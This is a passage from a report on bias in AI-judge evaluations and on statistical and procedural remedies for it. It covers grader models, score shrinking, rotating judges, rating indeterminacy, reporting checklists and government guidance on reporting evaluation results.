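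*log-odds that the first answer wins = difference between the systems + grader's leaning towards the first + grader's length preference × difference in length*

The model treats graders of the same type as related, so the estimate for a person who has rated only a few answers is partly based on other people's ratings. It produces a range of plausible values for every term. Dubois and colleagues simulated two judges that seemed to favour their own families. The ranges for the relevant terms partly overlapped, and the researchers concluded that Florence would need more data to be sure.

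All their examples use simulated data and illustrate how to read the results, but do not measure how often the method gives a false finding. Without trusted human scores, the models can estimate how much two judges disagree about A but not which judge is right. The length term has the same problem as LMSYS's style adjustment, since longer answers may win because they contain more content.

### Shrinking the scores

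Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a way to limit a judge's bias without human labels. They measure how much the judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's formatting. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The method guarantees that another change of the same kind will rarely move the final scores by more than a chosen amount.

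One trial applied a statistical correction to the scores of four judges, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the 500 ArenaHard questions. The allowed movement in the scores was 0.5, with a 1% chance of exceeding it. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the judges' original rankings.

That correlation shows that the method preserves most of a judge's ranking, which is useful only if the ranking was right. Suppose a judge puts A ahead of B by 0.8 points, 0.5 of which is favouritism. Shrinking every score's distance from the centre to a fifth reduces the lead to 0.16 points, but five-eighths of the lead is still favouritism. The standard error also shrinks to a fifth, so a significance test gives the same p-value as it did on the original scores. Noise would make a false positive less likely, but it would also hide real differences. The proof sets only an upper limit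 on the noise, and the guarantee still holds with almost no noise.

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the scores and can fail if the judge has a larger bias than the ones they measured. The method could help where an automated system acts on individual scores and a sudden jump would be harmful. When it is used to decide which of two systems is better, the system the judge favours still ranks higher.

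## Changes in how evaluations are designed, run and reported

Evaluators can prevent some biases before anyone scores an answer, and they can report enough about a study for readers to judge the biases that remain.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, the figure Arawjo cites.

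The count covers only papers that introduce a benchmark, not every paper that compares systems. Of these benchmarks, 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, while 17% used an AI judge and 13% used human ratings. The 16% is therefore weak evidence about judged comparisons. A paper that reported an ordinary standard error would also count towards the 16%, even if it did not account for its judge's bias, so the share that allowed for bias was probably smaller.

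The figure is approximate. GPT-4o mini did the first screening and may have wrongly excluded some papers. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a kappa-like measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also points out that a missing test does not mean the reported difference was noise.

### Blinding, order and the choice of raters

Blinding protects against preferences for a name or a type of author, and it takes very little effort. But raters often recognise a chatbot's style, so evaluators need to check that the blinding worked. They can ask raters, after the scoring, to guess who wrote each answer.

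If raters guess the author correctly 60% of the time, they may have recognised the author in 20% of comparisons and guessed at random in the rest. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, correct labels made people choose the AI's passage 7.5 percentage points less often. If recognising an author has the same effect as reading a label, recognition in 20% of comparisons would shift a win rate by 1.5 points. A study of about 4,300 comparisons would then have an even chance of a false finding. If raters recognised the author every time, a study of about 170 comparisons would have the same chance. Testing whether raters can identify authors also takes many guesses, because 60% correct out of only 100 is barely distinguishable from chance.

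Blinding the human raters does not remove a judge's bias. In Arawjo's essay example, the researcher blinds the raters and still reports a false difference.

Showing each pair of responses in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position, but it doubles the number of judgments. Human raters would remember the first showing, so evaluators usually show them each pair once and vary the order between pairs. Putting each system first in exactly half the pairs is safer than flipping a coin for each pair, which can produce an uneven split. If system A happened to come first in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the first position decided one verdict in six, A's win rate would be about 1.7 percentage points higher than with an even split.

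Raters who are independent of a study's authors have less stake in the result. There is little evidence that using them changes findings, since the raters in Ayers and colleagues' study were coauthors, those in Ruben and colleagues' study were members of the public, and both groups preferred the chatbot's answers. Independent experts cost money and may be hard to find, but raters without expertise may miss errors, as in the dispute over machine translation.

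An evaluator can test both the systems' usual answers and a length-limited set. This controls for length while still showing how the systems normally answer, but it doubles the cost.

Estimates of uncertainty are more accurate, and usually larger, when they account for variation between raters. The simplest method is to calculate each rater's average preference and treat each rater as one data point. With 20 raters, the overall average must be at least 2.09 standard errors from zero to be significant. The threshold rises to 2.78 with five raters and 4.30 with three, so a small panel has to show a very consistent preference.

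More flexible statistical models can use all the ratings at once. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from other variation. NIST illustrated this method with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A similar statistical model can include a term for each rater, as Dubois and colleagues' models do, but only if the evaluator has recorded who gave each rating.

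### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration limits how many chances an evaluator has to find a difference. For judged comparisons, the plan needs to specify the judge, its version and its instructions, as well as the statistical test. It should also state how the evaluator will handle answers that receive no usable verdict from the judge.

Trying several judges and reporting whichever gives a significant difference makes a false positive more likely, just as testing several measures does. If the judges have different biases, researchers also get more chances to find one that favours a particular system.

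Preregistration costs little money, but it requires evaluators to make decisions before seeing the data. They can still explore the results afterwards if they label those analyses as exploratory. Preregistration does not make the chosen judge fair, so a preregistered test of biased scores will give the same false result as any other test of those scores.

### Rotating the judges

Using five judges for every answer costs five times as much as using one. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose that the judges take turns. With 80 questions, the first judge scores every system's answers to questions 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second judge scores questions 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each judge covers 16 questions, and the total number of verdicts is the same as with a single judge.

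The method starts from a model of each score:

*score = system's ability + effect of the question + luck in this answer + judge's bias + random error*

Zhu and colleagues define the judges' biases to sum to zero across the panel, so the biases cancel when every judge scores the same number of answers.

They compared rotation with two other methods that use the same number of verdicts on each question. In one, all five judges score each answer. In the other, a judge is picked at random for each new answer. Variation between questions adds the same amount to the variance of a system's average score under all three methods, and the rest of the variance is proportional to the amounts below. The last column uses their estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B, which were 0.27 for chance variation in the answers, 0.95 for the judges' biases and 1.49 for random error.

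| Method | Sources of variance | Total for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All five judges score each answer | 5 × answers + random error | 2.82 |
| Random judge for each answer | answers + judges + random error | 2.70 |
| Rotation | answers + random error | 1.75 |

Rotation cuts this variance by 35% compared with random judges and by 38% compared with the full panel. It improves on the full panel because five verdicts cover five different answers instead of one. The calculation counts only verdicts, so this advantage would be smaller if producing the answers took substantial resources.

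Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, with three systems and five judges. Three of the judges were the systems themselves, and the others were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Here are the average scores out of 10:

| System | Judged by Qwen | Judged by Llama | Judged by GPT-5.2 | Average of all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 8.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 7.87 |
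| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 | 7.13 |

Qwen ranked itself first, although its lead was within the margin of error. Compared with the five-judge average, it scored itself about 0.9 points higher and GPT-5.2 about 0.8 points lower, a differential bias of 1.7 points.

The choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a system's score when a single random judge scored one answer to each question. Much of that variance came from some judges being harsher or more lenient overall, which largely cancels when the same judge scores both systems. In a comparison, rotating judges helps mainly by averaging their different preferences between the systems.

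Rotating judges can't remove a bias in their average score. If one of five judges favours system A by a full point and the other four are fair, A still gains 0.2 points on average. For Florence, that would mean a false positive rate of about 27% with 100 questions and 99% with 1,000. If all five judges favour longer answers, rotation doesn't reduce that bias at all. The formula doesn't capture this bias because it defines the judges' average as the true score.

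The MT-Bench scores suggest that the five-judge average may be wrong. GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen was 2.6 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 0.4 when Llama was and −0.1 when Qwen was. The average across all five judges was 1.6, so the lead must have averaged about 2.5 points when Gemini and Claude were the judges. If the scores from the three stronger judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude) are right, rotating through all five understates GPT-5.2's lead by almost a point.

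### Letting raters give more than one answer

Some answers have more than one reasonable rating. A comment may be toxic if the writer was serious but not if they were joking, and a rater who has to choose "toxic" or "not toxic" must resolve that doubt somehow. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

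Suppose 20 out of 100 raters would accept only "toxic" as a label, 50 would accept only "not toxic", and 30 would accept either. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, "toxic" gets 35 votes and "not toxic" gets 65. If a judge has the same mix of views but always chooses "toxic" when it would accept either label, it will answer "toxic" 50% of the time. It will appear to disagree with the raters, although it differs only in how it chooses when either label is acceptable.

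An evaluator cannot tell from forced votes how many raters thought both labels could apply, because a 35 to 65 split could also come from 100 raters who had no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of views from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several options apply, for example by offering "maybe". When raters can mark both options, 50% of the same 100 raters mark "toxic" and 80% mark "not toxic", and an evaluator can compare those figures with the judge's.

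The researchers tested eight commercial models, all now old, as judges on 11 rating tasks. Each model rated every item ten times as a forced choice and ten times by marking every option it would accept. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated which options people would have marked. They varied their assumption about how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate this rate directly for the judges, and on a task about the fluency of summaries, it ranged from about 10% to 53%.

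They then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it decided which answers to filter out and estimated how common a property was. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. Mistral Small, the best judge for filtering, had ranked seventh of eight on forced choices. In the fluency task, picking a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

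These results depend on how the human answers were simulated, including the assumption that the rate of hidden doubt is the same for every item in a task. They are good evidence that forced choices can lead evaluators to select the wrong judge, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. When hidden doubt was uncommon, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as the new method.

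A judge that is more lenient than people on borderline answers favors the system that gives more of them. Suppose 30% of system A's answers and 10% of system B's are borderline, and people fail all of them while the judge passes half. The judge then raises A's pass rate by 15 percentage points and B's by 5, which gives A a false advantage of 10 points.

Marking several options takes raters more effort, but evaluators may not need it for every item. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the problem. Clearer instructions take even less effort when evaluators can say in advance how to treat borderline cases.

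### Checklists for researchers

Arawjo offers a checklist for studies that combine human raters and AI judges. Under it, researchers should report the judge's exact version, instructions and settings. They should also explain how they chose the answers for human scoring, how they kept the data used to develop the judge separate from the study data, and how they recruited the raters and combined the raters' scores. The results should include the squared correlation between judge and human scores for each system, the correction used and the effective sample size. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system.

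Fiedler focuses on whether a correction can be trusted. He or she recommends that evaluators state whether the scores are raw or corrected, whether the systems share calibration labels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. Evaluators should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's *J*, and the difference in *J* between the systems, with intervals. If these measures look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

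That check would have given a clear warning about the biology questions but not about the mathematics questions. For biology, the 95% interval for the difference in Mistral Large's *J* was 0.13 to 0.46.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, asks researchers who average results over many datasets to match the strength of their claims to their evidence. Oh uses three checks. The average gap between two systems, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across datasets, should exceed 0.2. The leading system should win on more than 60% of the datasets, and reversing its lead should require removing more than 20% of them.

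Suppose A beats B by 10 points on one dataset and loses by one point on each of nine others. A's average is 0.1 points higher, but A fails all three checks: the standardised gap is only 0.03, A wins on only 10% of the datasets, and removing the dataset it won puts B ahead.

Oh applied the checks to the top systems on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten systems. Including more subjects did not make the rankings noticeably more stable.

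The checks take little work because they use existing results. But like the vote-removal test on Chatbot Arena, they cannot detect a bias that favours the same system throughout the results.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have published similar advice, mostly for automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced draft practices in January for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NIST intends developers, buyers and outside evaluators to adopt them voluntarily. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the AAIMES Network, the international network of government bodies mentioned earlier, leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, two of the stages at which bias can mislead.

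The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. A rival model that scores 87 may not be better. The paper also recommends that evaluators disclose an AI judge's version and instructions, the rubric given to human raters, and how far people checked the automated scores.

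The Institute treats judge errors separately from confidence intervals and suggests that human reviewers spot-check the judge's verdicts. A small spot check can reveal gross errors but not a small bias toward one system. If a judge grades 10% of answers wrongly and people check 50 answers from each of two systems, they can measure the judge's differential bias only to within about 12 percentage points. With 30 answers from each system, Arawjo's recommended minimum, the margin is about 16 points.

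### Who runs the evaluation and who can publish it

The people who run an evaluation may benefit from a particular result. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission that lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the system's developer, so that readers can decide whether they need independent tests. Readers can also use the disclosure to work out where to look for choices that may have favoured one side, although it does not make the study fairer.

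A developer that controls which studies are published can create a false finding even if every study is fair, just as it can by publishing only the best of several leaderboard scores. If it pays for 20 independent comparisons with an equally good rival, it has about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant win. If it can block the other reports, readers may see only that win. The right to delay a report can have a similar but temporary effect if favourable results appear before a product launch and unfavourable ones after it.

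An evaluator's independence depends partly on who can publish, redact or delay the results. Some redactions are justified. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to withhold dangerous information, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers might use for training. But secrecy makes biased scoring harder to find. For example, both teams that re-examined Microsoft's translation claim used data that the company had released. As a compromise, the institute suggests sharing sensitive material with trusted parties, such as governments or independent oversight bodies, which could then rescore a sample without making the questions public.

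### Cost and adoption

The most serious practical objection is the cost of trusted human labels. To measure the judge's differential bias in the spot-check example to within two percentage points, evaluators would have to check about 1,900 answers from each system. At 20 minutes an answer, roughly what Recchia and colleagues' participants spent on each difficult question, this would take almost 1,300 hours. Few evaluators can afford that much expert time, so many comparisons between similar systems will remain inconclusive even if evaluators follow every recommendation.

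Researchers may also follow a checklist only superficially. A paper could truthfully report a kappa of 0.85, a confidence interval and the judge's full instructions, even if the judge showed the 15-point favouritism in the earlier example. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

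Oh argues that individual researchers have little reason to make weaker claims while their competitors make strong ones, and wants conferences to set the rules. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of paper abstracts claim state-of-the-art performance.

Evaluation practice shows some signs of change. Chatbot Arena and the forecasting benchmark FEV-Bench publish confidence intervals, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has produced a template for evaluation reports. But Arawjo's 2026 search of a major computer science library for "prediction-powered inference" returned only ten results. Arawjo also found that two widely used commercial evaluation tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, did not report uncertainty.

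Arawjo tested the statistical methods extensively but did not study whether people who use the software make better decisions. Published claims are also hard to check. Arawjo requested the data behind several papers that had run tests on raw judge scores, but the researchers could not share it because of ethics restrictions. Researchers could sometimes avoid this problem by asking participants before the study for permission to share anonymous scores.
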